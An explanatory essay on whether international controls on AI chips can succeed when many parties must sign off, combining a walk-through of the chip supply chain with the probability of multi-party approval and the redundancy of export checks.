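# How many independent sign-offs can an international compute governance regime survive?

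## Whose cooperation does a control on AI chips need?

Compute governance is the attempt to steer artificial intelligence by controlling the computing power it runs on. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) defines compute as the processing power that AI models require for training or running. Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetical step on a number with a decimal point. Nearly all the compute that matters for large models comes from specialised chips called AI accelerators, most of which Nvidia designs.

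Governments have focused on chips largely because the other ingredients of AI are hard to control. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons why compute is different. It is detectable, since a big training run needs a building full of machines and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, since a seller can refuse to supply a chip, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. And it is quantifiable, since arithmetic operations are easy to count. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds that governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained it, so they regulate the quantity of compute as a rough proxy for the danger.

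The American controls, which date from October 2022, aim to keep Chinese companies from getting the compute that frontier models need, for both military and civilian purposes, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Other people want controls that would let the world slow or stop dangerous training runs wherever they happen. No single government designs the chips, makes them, ships them and runs the data centres, so either kind of control works only if many companies and agencies in several countries each do their part.

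### Licences, inspections and customer checks

An export control is a law that bars certain goods from leaving a country, or from reaching certain buyers, without the state's permission. An export licence is permission for one particular sale or transfer. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and grants the licences. Whether an export needs a licence depends on what the item can do technically, where it is going, who will use it and for what. BIS says relatively few commercial exports need one. It still processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, taking an average of 62 days for each, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Those figures cover goods of every kind, of which AI chips are only a part.

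In an end-use check, a US government official visits a foreign buyer to see whether the goods are there and being used as the paperwork promised. The visit takes place either before shipment (a pre-licence check) or after delivery (a post-shipment verification), and is rated favourable, unfavourable or unverified. Unverified means that the inspector could not get in, could not find the business, or could not work out what had happened to the goods. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) covers 676 checks relating mainly to the controls on Russia and Belarus. Of these, 94, or about one in seven, were unverified, and another 38 were unfavourable.

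The inspector is looking for diversion, which means sending controlled goods to a forbidden destination or user after a sale that looked lawful. Diverted goods often travel through an intermediate country, but so do many lawful shipments.

A know-your-customer (KYC) duty, an idea from banking, moves some of the work to the seller. In the version Ansari describes for cloud companies, the provider establishes who the customer is, who owns and runs it, and what it wants the compute for. Ansari also notes that a customer turned away by one provider can get around the check by splitting the job among several others.

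### One server, thirteen parties

A *sign-off* is any point where a separate party must do its part for a control to work. The easiest way to find the sign-offs is to follow one machine. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) follows an accelerator from specification to data centre, though it describes the actual process as more of a network than a line. The example here is an invented but ordinary sale of a server with eight Nvidia accelerators, bound for a data-centre company in Malaysia in December 2026.

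Nvidia designs the chip in California. The design determines the chip's total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power in US export rules, and so whether its sale will need a licence. Few firms design such chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chip sales, follows six designers: Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, and the Chinese firms Huawei and Cambricon.

A TSMC factory in Taiwan then makes the chip. US rules require chip factories and packaging firms to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre part. If the designer lacks approved or authorised status, there are only a few ways to rebut this presumption, so the factory in effect vouches for the designer. This is also the stage at which to catch a shell company ordering on behalf of a blacklisted one.

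The next component is high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the processor. Three companies sell nearly all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50% of revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to estimates in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) (the shares total 101% because of rounding). These firms have no say in where the finished server goes. Their sign-off concerns memory sold separately, which US rules control as an item in its own right and which a Chinese designer would want for its accelerators.

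TSMC packages processor and memory together, and a server maker mounts the result in boards and racks. After this point the hardware gets harder to trace. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes part of the hardware chain, with its many components spread over Asia, the US and countries such as Mexico, as much harder to trace than the chips themselves. The server maker may sell direct or through a distributor, who may sell to another distributor. The final seller is supposed to know that the Malaysian company is a real business with a real data centre. A shipper books the freight and declares what is in the crate. Customs officers in the exporting country, at a transit port and in Malaysia each see the declaration and can open the crate.

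The data-centre operator takes delivery and undertakes to keep the machines where they are. But it probably rents them out, so there is one more party, the cloud customer, who may be anywhere. Remote access means using chips over a network without possessing them, and no customs officer will ever see it. (BIS issued a rule about this in November 2026.)

The control also needs the cooperation of two parties outside the supply route, the licensing agency and the inspector. BIS has to approve this sale because companies in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil must now apply for US licences, as The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) reports. For inspections, BIS had 25 enforcement officials posted abroad in July 2026, when its head asked Congress to pay for 65 (Kessler, *FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). In the 2025 fiscal year it completed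 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, and officers at embassies and consulates did about 88% of them. If there were roughly 25 of those officers then too, they averaged more than sixty checks each, covering everything the US controls, not only chips. Only 54 of the 1,840 checks took place before shipment.

That makes thirteen parties, counting the three customs services separately.

| Party | What it signs off | Which government can compel it | Roughly how many worldwide |
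|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | The chip's rating under export rules; the first buyer | US; China for Huawei and Cambricon | Six of any size |
| Chip factory | Who the designer really is | Taiwan, South Korea or China; the US through its rules on American technology | One giant and a few rivals; under 20 plants for AI chips |
| Memory maker | Buyers of loose high-bandwidth memory | South Korea, US | Three |
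| Server maker | The buyer of the finished machine | US, Taiwan, wherever the plant stands | Dozens (a guess) |
| Distributor | That the customer is real and will keep the goods | Country of registration | Hundreds (a guess) |
| Shipper | Contents, destination and recipient | Countries of its offices and ports | Thousands (a guess) |
| Customs, exporting country | That crate, papers and licence match | Its own | One per country |
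| Customs, transit country | That the crate leaves for the declared place | Its own | One per country |
| Customs, receiving country | What arrived, and for whom | Its own | One per country |
| Data-centre operator | Where the machines are and who rents them | Host country; the US by refusing more chips | Five own most of the compute; hundreds of others (a guess) |
| Cloud customer | Its own identity, owners and purpose | Its home country | Thousands at least (a guess) |
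| Licensing agency | That this sale may go ahead | Its own | One for US law; one more in each country with its own controls |
| Inspector | That the goods are where the papers put them | US, but the visit needs the host country's cooperation | 25 BIS officials abroad |

The last column contains guesses. The United States requires arms exporters to register, but not companies that export commercial goods such as chips, so there is no list to count from. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* describes the firms that integrate and equip data centres only as "numerous".

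### Narrow at the top, wide at the bottom

The upper rows of the table contain unusually few firms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of plants necessary for AI chips below 20, few enough to watch one by one. TSMC had 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, according to figures from the same market tracker in Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). That market includes chips for cars and washing machines, and production of the most advanced chips is even more concentrated.

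Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures market concentration across most of the AI supply chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. Akimitsu's scores are equivalent to one firm for the machines that print the most advanced chips (ASML, in the Netherlands), 1.2 for advanced packaging, 2.4 for high-bandwidth memory, 4.9 for chip-design software and 7.1 for cloud services. Nuclear technology is much less concentrated. Belfield notes that each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chain have one to three companies.

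So far this is good news for anyone designing a control, and advocates of compute governance lean on it heavily. There are two complications.

Some parts of the chip supply chain that depend on a few suppliers are not in friendly countries. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips. Beijing put gallium under export licensing in 2023 and banned its sale to the United States in 2024. When a product has few suppliers, the governments that have them in their territory gain leverage.

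The second matters more for counting sign-offs. Because the index squares market shares, it gives small firms almost no weight. A reseller with 0.1% of a market adds 0.01 to the score, and a hundred such resellers, with a tenth of the market between them, add one point out of 10,000. That is appropriate for antitrust, since none of the hundred can push up prices. But a smuggler needs only one firm that will sign for the shipment, so each of the hundred resellers is a possible way around a control.

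Ownership of the chips follows the same pattern. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. An official could meet with all of their compliance chiefs at once. The other 29% belongs to Chinese firms, which hold both domestic and American chips, and to smaller cloud companies, governments and AI developers in dozens of countries.

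### Approvals and checks

A "sign-off" can be either an approval or a check. An *approval* is consent required before a control can exist or a lawful sale can go ahead. The Dutch government gives one when it agrees to restrict ASML's exports, and BIS gives one when it grants a licence. A *check* is an opportunity for someone to notice a forbidden transfer and stop it, such as when a distributor refuses to sell to a customer with no premises or a customs officer inspects a shipment.

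The same party often handles both approvals and checks. BIS grants the licence and then sends the inspector. A foreign government decides whether to write a matching rule, and its customs officers may or may not enforce it. Checks can also depend on approvals. Before an end-use check, BIS staff notify the foreign government or the company and arrange the visit with them and the local US embassy, so a host that repeatedly rejects the proposed dates can block the check without breaking US law.

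Approvals also depend on checks. The January 2026 US rule on selling certain advanced chips to China, published in the Federal Register, sets conditions for a licence. The chips must not use up factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume of the same product sold for use in the United States. The Chinese recipient must also run rigorous know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. One agency grants the approval, but it depends on the seller's sales figures, the factory's order book and the diligence of the buyer, which is the party the controls target.

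### American law with a long reach

No single international regime controls AI chips as of December 2026. There is no treaty, no inspectorate and no common register of who owns the chips. Several researchers have proposed such measures, but Ansari found in April 2026 that the proposals were still conceptual or in early negotiation.

The existing control is US law that applies far outside the United States. It works mainly through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American jurisdiction to chips that foreign factories make with American technology or software. Practically every advanced factory, including TSMC's, depends on some. For advanced computing chips, the rule covers shipments to any destination. Licence requirements also depend on the buyer's nationality. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing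 Items* (May 2026) spelled out that a sale needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the buyer itself is. A sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur therefore needs a licence.

Allies match some of this. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reports that several trade agreements now commit partners to align their export controls with American ones and to cooperate on enforcement, but it concedes that gaps remain, above all on chipmaking equipment. The most ambitious American attempt to license AI chips everywhere, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, never took effect in practice, and BIS formally removed most of it in November 2026.

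This is why the table's third column often has two answers. A distributor in Kuala Lumpur is subject to Malaysian police and courts but depends on American chips. The US government can cut off the distributor's supply, and it can prosecute the company if its managers come within reach of US authorities. But it needs Malaysia's cooperation to search the warehouse.

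## How fast do the odds fall as more parties must agree?

Any party whose consent a control needs can hold it up, so the chance of getting every consent shrinks with each party that joins the list. Two political scientists worked out how fast it shrinks in the early 1970s, while trying to explain why a jobs programme in California had got almost nowhere. Their arithmetic is about approvals. (It runs the other way for checks, where the smuggler is the one who needs everybody to let the crate pass.)

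### Thirty decisions and seventy clearances

In 1966 the Economic Development Administration (EDA), which like BIS belongs to the US Commerce Department, promised the port city of Oakland about $23 million in grants and loans. O'Toole recounts in *The EDA in Oakland* (2011) that the project was to build a hangar and a terminal. A private company would lease them, expand, and hire minority workers into permanent jobs. Washington had already appropriated the money, local officials seemed to like the idea, and there was little open conflict, yet several years later almost nothing had happened.

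Pressman and Wildavsky (1973) wrote in *Implementation* that the causes of the failure they studied "were of a prosaic and everyday character". People had to keep to agreements they had already made, and many participants had to consent along the way.

In the Oakland study, a decision point is any moment when someone must register agreement before the programme can go on, and a clearance is one participant's consent at that point. The Oakland project had 30 decision points and 70 clearances, so a typical decision needed the consent of two or three people or agencies.

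Most of those participants favoured jobs for the unemployed. Pressman and Wildavsky explain at length why people who share a goal still delay the projects meant to achieve it. Some had conflicting commitments. For example, the federal department for health and education saw EDA's training plan as competing for money that its own local training centre wanted. Some preferred other work, like the EDA staff who thought their agency existed to help small towns and rural areas. Others agreed but were in no hurry, or turned out to have no power to deliver. The same could easily happen with compute controls. A government can sincerely want to keep AI chips away from a foreign army and still object to a rule that costs its own manufacturer sales.

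Pressman and Wildavsky's count of 70 also leaves out the stages at which Washington created and funded the policy. A count for an international control has to include those early stages, because governments must first agree on the rule, and each government's consent is a clearance too.

O'Toole admires the book's influence, but he doubts Pressman and Wildavsky's claim to have opened a new field and says they fitted their theory to the story after the event. That is a fair warning about the count of 70 clearances. They counted clearances on a project they already knew had stalled, and one stalled project cannot show that the number of clearances caused the stall. Plenty of finished buildings must have needed dozens of consents too.

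### From one probability to seventy

Suppose that each party agrees with probability *p*, and that the answers are independent, meaning that one party's answer tells you nothing about another's. The probability that all *n* parties agree is then *p*ⁿ. Ten parties who are each 90% likely to agree will all do so only about 35% of the time.

To find how many approvals a project can bear, decide what chance of success you would settle for and call it *S*. The project needs *p*ⁿ to be at least *S*. Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln *p* ≥ ln *S*. Because *p* is less than 1, ln *p* is negative, and dividing by a negative number turns the inequality round:

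*n* ≤ ln *S* / ln *p*

At *p* = 0.95, the odds of success are even at ln 0.5 / ln 0.95 = −0.693 / −0.0513, or about 13.5 approvals. A project can therefore need up to 13 approvals and still be slightly more likely to succeed than fail, but a fourteenth lowers its chance below half.

| Chance that each party agrees | Approvals a project survives at a 50% target | Approvals it survives at a 90% target | Chance that all 70 Oakland clearances succeed |
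|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 692 | 105 | 93% |
| 0.99 | 68 | 10 | 49% |
| 0.95 | 13 | 2 | 2.8% |
| 0.90 | 6 | 1 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 0.80 | 3 | 0 | 1 in 6 million |

The zero means that a single approval at 0.80 already misses a 90% target.

When parties rarely refuse, dividing 0.69 by each party's chance of refusing gives roughly the number of approvals a project can require and still have even odds of getting them all. For a 90% chance, the numerator is 0.105. If each party refuses 1% of the time, the even-odds estimate is 69 approvals, and the exact figure is 68.

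The formula can also be used to find how often each party must agree for a project to reach a given chance of approval. For a project with 70 clearances to have a 50% chance, each party must agree 99% of the time. For a 90% chance, each must agree 99.85% of the time, or refuse about one request in 670. Few people would expect such consistent agreement from their own colleagues, and fewer would expect it from a foreign ministry.

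Real parties differ in how likely they are to agree, and the chance that all of them agree is the product of their separate probabilities. That chance can be lower than the average suggests. If nine parties each agree 99% of the time and a tenth agrees 50% of the time, all ten agree 46% of the time. Their average is 94%, but ten parties who each agreed 94% of the time would all agree 54% of the time. The doubtful party also matters far more than the others. Making the nine reliable parties certain to agree would raise the total only to 50%, while moving the doubtful party from 50% to 60% would raise it to 55%. So a diplomat with limited time should use it on the one doubtful government, and a long list of easy supporters is poor evidence that a control is close to being adopted.

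### What a refusal costs

Governments build many things, though the table implies they would build almost nothing. Pressman and Wildavsky knew this, and in their book's subtitle they expressed amazement that federal programmes work at all. They give part of the explanation when they describe the vetoes in Oakland as "not permanent but conditional". A party that refuses usually does so only until somebody changes the terms, which takes time.

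*Can Implementation Work?*, a teaching text on public policy, quotes the book as predicting that "new programs will fail to get off the ground" and that those that do start will be slow to do so. The second, milder prediction is more believable.

How long a party delays a programme depends on who it is. Boulay (1981), in *Local Implementation of Public Policy*, identified three elements in the book's account of delay: how intensely the people deciding care, what resources they have, and how hostile they are to the programme. An official who mildly dislikes a plan and has no staff to fight it will delay it by a week or two, while a well-funded agency that hates the plan can delay it by a year.

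More clearances also mean more delay, though delays add up rather than multiply as probabilities do. Suppose that each of 70 clearances takes three weeks on average. Done one after another, they take 210 weeks, or about four years. If the agency could send all 70 requests at once, it would wait only for the slowest reply. Waiting times typically vary in a lopsided way, with most replies coming quickly and a few dragging on. If they follow an exponential distribution, which has this shape, the last reply would arrive after about 15 weeks. Most approvals fall somewhere between these cases because a few clearances must wait for others, as when a shipper cannot book freight for a server until it has a licence.

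At the average pace of a BIS licence in 2025, three approvals in a row take six months, even if every answer is yes.

Delay does more lasting harm to a chip control than to a jobs programme. A hangar that opens four years late can still be used, but buyers who see a chip rule coming can stock up before it takes effect.

### Asking again

Elinor Bowen, the critic later writers cite most on this subject, replied to Pressman and Wildavsky in 1982. She did not object to multiplying probabilities, but argued that they had used only one of the rules of probability and that the others (the rule for alternatives and the rule for events that affect one another) make success look much more likely. Those other rules also suggest things officials can do.

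The simplest way to improve the odds is to ask again, since an official can return with better terms if a refusal is conditional. Suppose each party agrees to a request 80% of the time, and the official may ask three times. A party blocks the project only if it refuses all three requests, which happens with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. Each clearance then succeeds with probability 0.992, and 70 such clearances all succeed 57% of the time. The chance that all 70 succeed is one in six million with one try each, 6% with two, and 89% with four.

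Asking again also adds little work. With at most three tries for each clearance, the official makes about 87 requests instead of 70, because most parties agree the first time.

This is a strong reply, and it probably explains most of why government works better than the table suggests. But the calculation treats a party's second answer as independent of its first, when a refusal is often strong evidence that the party will refuse again. Suppose that 5% of parties will never agree on any terms, and that the other 95% agree about 84% of the time whenever they are asked. A first request still succeeds 80% of the time, as before. But the chance of getting all 70 clearances is only 2% with three tries per party, and less than 3% with unlimited tries. Persistence overcomes refusals caused by bad timing, missing paperwork or a clumsy first offer. After that, the project's chances depend on whether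 any of the parties it needs will never agree.

For any proposed control, the useful number is the share of refusals that will never change. China's refusal of a control aimed at China is an obvious example. A regime that asked every country to join would probably face several more, and its sponsors' patience would not change the result much.

Bowen also recommends packaging, or settling several clearances in one decision. If EDA had grouped its 70 clearances into ten bundles, and each bundle had the same 0.8 chance as a single clearance, all ten would have passed 11% of the time on the first try and 92% of the time with three tries each. A bundle gives the other side more to dislike, so its chance is probably lower than that of any single item in it. But seven separate clearances at 0.8 all succeed only 21% of the time, so a bundle of seven is worth offering if its chance is above 21%. The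 trade agreements in which partners promise to align their export controls with American ones are bundles of this kind. A government that would reject a chip rule by itself may accept it along with lower tariffs.

Officials can also create a bandwagon by ordering their requests so that each yes makes the next one more likely. Suppose the first party has a 10% chance of refusing, and each agreement halves the next party's chance of refusing, to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Ten parties then all agree 81% of the time, compared with 35% if each had a 10% chance of refusing. A hundred parties also all agree 81% of the time, because later refusals become so rare. Under these assumptions, nearly all the risk comes from the first few parties, so the order in which officials approach them matters a great deal and the length of the list hardly matters.

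The last tactic is policy reduction, which means cutting the programme so that it needs fewer clearances. Dropping half of the 70 clearances raises the odds from 49% to 70% if each party agrees 99% of the time, and from 3% to 17% if each agrees 95% of the time. This leaves half a programme, and the value of half a chip control depends on which half remains, because buyers can go to any supplier the reduced rule leaves out.

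### Numbers that nobody measured

All these calculations depend on the value chosen for *p*. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, checked the source of Pressman and Wildavsky's range of probabilities and concluded that it had no empirical basis. He also tested how much the model's result changes with its inputs, and concluded that the supposed proof that programmes should fail depends on its assumptions and computations.

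If a project needs 70 independent clearances and each has a 99% chance of being granted, the project has about an even chance of going ahead. Its chance falls to 24% if each clearance has a 98% chance, and to below 3% at 95%. Nobody can tell by talking to officials whether they agree 98% or 99% of the time. Estimating a party's rate of agreement to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, would take records of more than 2,000 comparable decisions.

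Such records could exist for some sign-offs. BIS handles tens of thousands of licence applications a year, and a statistician could estimate how often it approves a given kind of sale. The rate at which governments agree to new multilateral chip controls can't be estimated this way, because they have made only a handful of such decisions, each different. A table like the one above is therefore a fair guide to how the odds fall as more parties must agree, but it is nearly useless as a forecast for any particular regime unless the forecaster can defend *p*.

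*p* is also ambiguous, since it could mean the chance that a party agrees when an official first asks or the chance that it ever agrees. In Bowen's example, the same party has a *p* of 0.8 on one reading and 0.992 on the other, and this difference alone moves the odds from hopeless to slightly better than even. People who quote small probabilities for large coalitions rarely say which they mean.

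Alexander also concludes that the model fits only one special case of implementation. The formula *p*ⁿ holds exactly when every consent is necessary, each party answers once, and no answer affects another. Officials usually try to avoid that situation. They look for substitutes when one agency refuses, ask again, and get their superiors to put pressure on each other. Alexander ends by suggesting that success may require organisations to depend on one another. If so, independence would be an unusually bad case rather than a typical one, and should not be treated as the neutral starting point.

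In *The thesis of incongruent implementation*, Hupe (2011) names the basic claim and describes it as the idea that the more links there are between intention and result, the smaller the chance that the two match. Hupe found this view still common among policy makers, but researchers had hardly investigated it since Bowen's critique. They had instead studied, in several separate fields, the variables that come between a government's intentions and its performance, and Hupe reviews that work.

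Nearly four decades after the book appeared, its best-known idea was still mostly untested in the form people repeat. A test would need many programmes of similar difficulty with different numbers of links, but difficult programmes tend to have more links because they are difficult. The multiplication is certain, but whether real programmes resemble it closely enough for the number of links to predict failure is an open question, and chip controls provide only a small sample for answering it.

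### Ten parties, one political climate

A simple calculation illustrates Alexander's point about interdependence. If ten governments each have a 90% chance of agreeing to a control, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten agree is about 35%.

Now suppose that they share a political climate. It is good with probability 0.8, and then each government agrees with probability 0.98. Otherwise it is bad, and each agrees with probability 0.58. Any single government still says yes 90% of the time, because 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.90. Someone who studied the ten one by one would notice no difference from the independent case. But the chance that all ten agree is now

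0.8 × 0.98¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.58¹⁰ = 0.654 + 0.001,

or about 65%. The reason is that refusals now come in clumps. In the independent case they are scattered over many attempts, and about two attempts in three catch at least one. With a shared climate the bad years soak up most of the refusals, which leaves the good years nearly free of them.

One way to express this is to ask how many independent parties would be just as hard to win over.

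| Parties, each agreeing 90% of the time | All agree if independent | All agree with a shared climate | Equally hard number of independent parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 65% | 4 |
| 30 | 4% | 44% | 8 |
| 70 | 0.06% | 19% | 16 |

Ten governments that read the same newspapers and worry about the same rival can be about as hard to bring together as four that do not. Counting governments overstates the difficulty when their decisions are correlated. The numbers 0.8, 0.98 and 0.58 are invented, and different ones would give a different equivalent number of governments. If the ten governments always gave the same answer, all of them would agree 90% of the time and the group would count as one party.

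The ten parties agree 82% of the time when the shared climate is good, but only about once in 230 attempts when it is bad. A sponsor therefore gains little by asking again next month if the climate is still bad. This also limits Bowen's persistence, because the repeated requests all fail for the same reason. It makes more sense to have the text ready and wait, since a shock that alarms everybody at once, such as a serious accident or a war, can bring ten signatures in a few weeks after years with none.

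Dependence can also lower the odds of agreement. Suppose ten governments each agree 90% of the time but take turns refusing, so that exactly one refuses on every occasion. The group never agrees, even though each government is as reliable as before. Export controls have a milder version of this problem. When most suppliers stop selling, the buyer will pay more to those that have not, so every government that joins makes it more profitable for the last one to stay outside. A yes from one party then lowers the chance of a yes from another, and *p*ⁿ overestimates the odds of agreement.

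If ten parties each agree 90% of the time, the chance that all of them agree can be anything from zero to 90%, depending on how their decisions are correlated. Fear of a common adversary probably pulls governments together on chip controls, while the prospect of taking sales that competitors lose probably pulls them apart. Anyone who gives a single figure has to judge which effect is stronger.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

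In August 2015 the American statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance at each stage gives about a 2% chance of getting through all six. Trump won the nomination the following year. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used the case to describe what he called the multiple-stage fallacy, a way of making almost anything look unlikely by breaking it into steps.

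Yudkowsky gives three reasons why such estimates come out too low. Kaufman (2016) lists them in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* to ask whether the method should be called a fallacy.

The main criticism is that people multiply the wrong probabilities. The probability for the fourth stage should be the chance of passing it given that the project has already passed the other three, and a world where that has happened may look quite different from today's. On this account, Silver should have imagined that Trump had just won a string of primaries, then asked how he would do at the convention. Even people who know this rule find it hard to adjust their expectations enough for a world they have not yet seen.

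In the example of ten governments with a shared climate, the first agrees with probability 0.90. Its agreement is evidence that the climate is good, so the second then agrees with probability 0.93. If all the earlier governments have agreed, the probability is 0.95 for the third and 0.98 for the tenth. A forecaster who uses 0.90 for all ten estimates a 35% chance that they all agree, when the true chance is 65%.

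Yudkowsky's other reasons concern how people choose the stages and assign probabilities to them. They include stages that are not strictly necessary, because the outcome could be reached another way. They also avoid probabilities close to 1, since careful people do not like to sound overconfident. The wiki entry *multiple stage fallacy* illustrates the second reason with the betting markets of late March 2016, which gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination. That price implies roughly an 80% chance of collecting enough delegates and a 90% chance of surviving the convention afterwards. According to the entry, a forecaster who said 90% without the market to point to would have been lectured about how often people are wrong when they claim to be 90% sure.

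*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that slightly underestimating the probability of every step in a long enough list produces a tiny overall probability, even though each estimate looks reasonable. If twenty independent approvals each have a 99% chance, all of them succeed 82% of the time. Estimating each at 95% instead lowers that figure to 36%.

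The post's title refers to the opposite error, which is to list many ways something could happen and treat them as separate chances. Bowen's repeated tries are open to that objection, since three requests to the same stubborn ministry are hardly separate chances.

The multiplication itself is sound, since the chance that A, B and C all happen always equals the chance of A, times the chance of B given A, times the chance of C given both. The fallacy lies in the estimates people put into it. There is also old evidence that people left to themselves make the opposite mistake. In a 1974 passage reprinted by the website Farnam Street, Daniel Kahneman reports experiments in which people overestimated the chance that several things would all happen. He attributes this to anchoring, in which people start from the probability of a single step, say 90%, and do not move far enough down from it.

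The two findings are compatible. People who consider a plan as a whole, as the Oakland officials did, see a series of likely steps and feel confident, while people who split the same plan into twenty steps and give each a cautious probability become pessimistic. Pressman and Wildavsky wrote to correct the officials' confidence, but their table can easily mislead people who estimate each step separately into too much pessimism.

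For a compute control this comes down to two habits. One is to ask about each government on the assumption that the earlier ones have signed: how likely is Japan to restrict a machine if the Netherlands already does? The other is to be strict about which consents belong on the list at all. A control on ASML's chip-printing machines cannot do without the Dutch government. A control on assembled servers could probably lose a small assembling country and still slow a buyer down, so that country's refusal is a leak rather than a veto, and its probability has no place in the product. (A quorum rule writes the same allowance into the agreement itself.)

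## When does an extra sign-off strengthen a control instead of weakening it?

Like the officials in Oakland, a smuggler needs every sign-off. Suppose a server must get past four checks, and each independently catches half of the forbidden shipments that reach it. Half the forbidden shipments get past the first check, a quarter get past the first two, and one in sixteen gets past all four. Together, these four weak checks stop fifteen in sixteen.

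If each check catches a share *c* of the smuggled shipments that reach it, *m* independent checks let through a share (1 − *c*)ᵐ. The same formula gives a project's chance of surviving *m* independent approvals, where *c* is the chance that each one blocks it. Letting through no more than 1% of smuggled shipments takes two checks that each catch 90%, seven that each catch half, or 44 that each catch a tenth.

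The political scientist Martin Landau brought this idea into public administration in a 1969 essay, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. He opens with a flight on an airliner with a faulty rudder. The pilot landed safely and later explained that he had compensated with other features of the aircraft. Landau concluded that airliners are reliable because they are so redundant.

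Administrators at the time wanted a government in which no two offices did the same job. Landau answered them with John von Neumann's proof that enough unreliable parts can form a system of any reliability you like. The system need not have many extra parts. In a passage reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), Landau notes that reliability grows geometrically while redundancy grows only arithmetically. In the smuggler's case, for example, each coin-tossing official the agency adds cuts the leak in half.

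Landau had a second argument, which gets less attention. An organisation with the bare minimum of parts cannot detect its own errors, according to a passage in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021). Suppose two inspectors examine the same shipments without conferring. One finds 20 forbidden shipments, the other finds 25, and ten appear on both lists. The first inspector found ten of the second's 25, so he probably catches about 40% of everything, which puts the true total near 50. Between them they found 35 and missed about 15. A single inspector would have reported 20 and had no idea what he was missing. (If both have the same blind spot, the estimate comes out too low.)

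Landau and Chisholm (1988), in *The Arrogance of Optimism*, took the case further by attacking efficiency itself. The leaner an organisation is, they argue, the more easily one failure brings it down. One of their examples is Chrysler, which stopped keeping an inventory of parts and then had to idle 21,000 workers at plants that were not on strike. But they accept that spending on reliability has an optimum, and would duplicate parts only where a failure could end the entire programme.

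### Four engines and one cloud

In 1982 a British Airways 747 flew into volcanic ash near Jakarta and lost all four engines. It could have flown on one engine. The crew restarted the engines only after the aircraft had descended out of the cloud.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several parts fail because of one shared cause. Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that it can undo the benefit of redundancy. The nuclear industry did much of the early work on the problem, starting with an American reactor safety study in 1975. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reports from experience that a higher potential for common-cause failure often adds substantially to the risk from a fault.

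The beta-factor model is the simplest way to model shared failures. It assumes that a fraction β of each part's failures comes from a cause that disables the whole group at once, and that the rest are independent. If ten parts each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10²⁰ trials. If one in a hundred of each part's failures has a shared cause, all ten fail together about once in 10,000 trials.

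For a chip shipment the shared cause is typically a piece of paper. The distributor, the shipper and the customs officers may all rely on the same certificate naming the final user. Suppose a forged certificate fools all four checks 20% of the time, and the rest of the time each check independently catches half. The share that gets through is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5⁴ = 0.2 + 0.05 = 25%.

The four checks now catch only as many shipments as two independent ones would. Some of the loss comes from each check missing 60% of shipments instead of 50%, but most of it comes from the checks failing together. If each check again caught half of all shipments, but the forgery still fooled all four 20% of the time, about 22% of shipments would get through.

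An extra check helps much more if it doesn't rely on the same certificate as the others. Suppose the agency's four checks let through 25%, and it adds an official who normally catches half of what reaches him. If he relies on the same certificate, the leak falls to 22.5%. If he inspects the data centre instead, it falls to 12.5%. Even ten checks that rely on the certificate let through 20.1%, and no number of them can bring the leak below 20%. Making the certificate harder to forge also helps more than adding checks that rely on it. With four checks, halving the forger's success rate to 10% reduces the leak to 15.6%, while doubling the number of checks to eight only reduces it to 20.3%.

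Blanken and Lepore's *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy* (2012) makes a similar distinction for militaries. It uses "true redundancy" for identical units that do the same job, such as parallel communication lines, and "mission overlap" for different kinds of unit that could each do the job alone, such as America's nuclear bombers, submarines and land-based missiles. Mission overlap protects better against a forger, because a trick that works on one kind of check is less likely to work on another.

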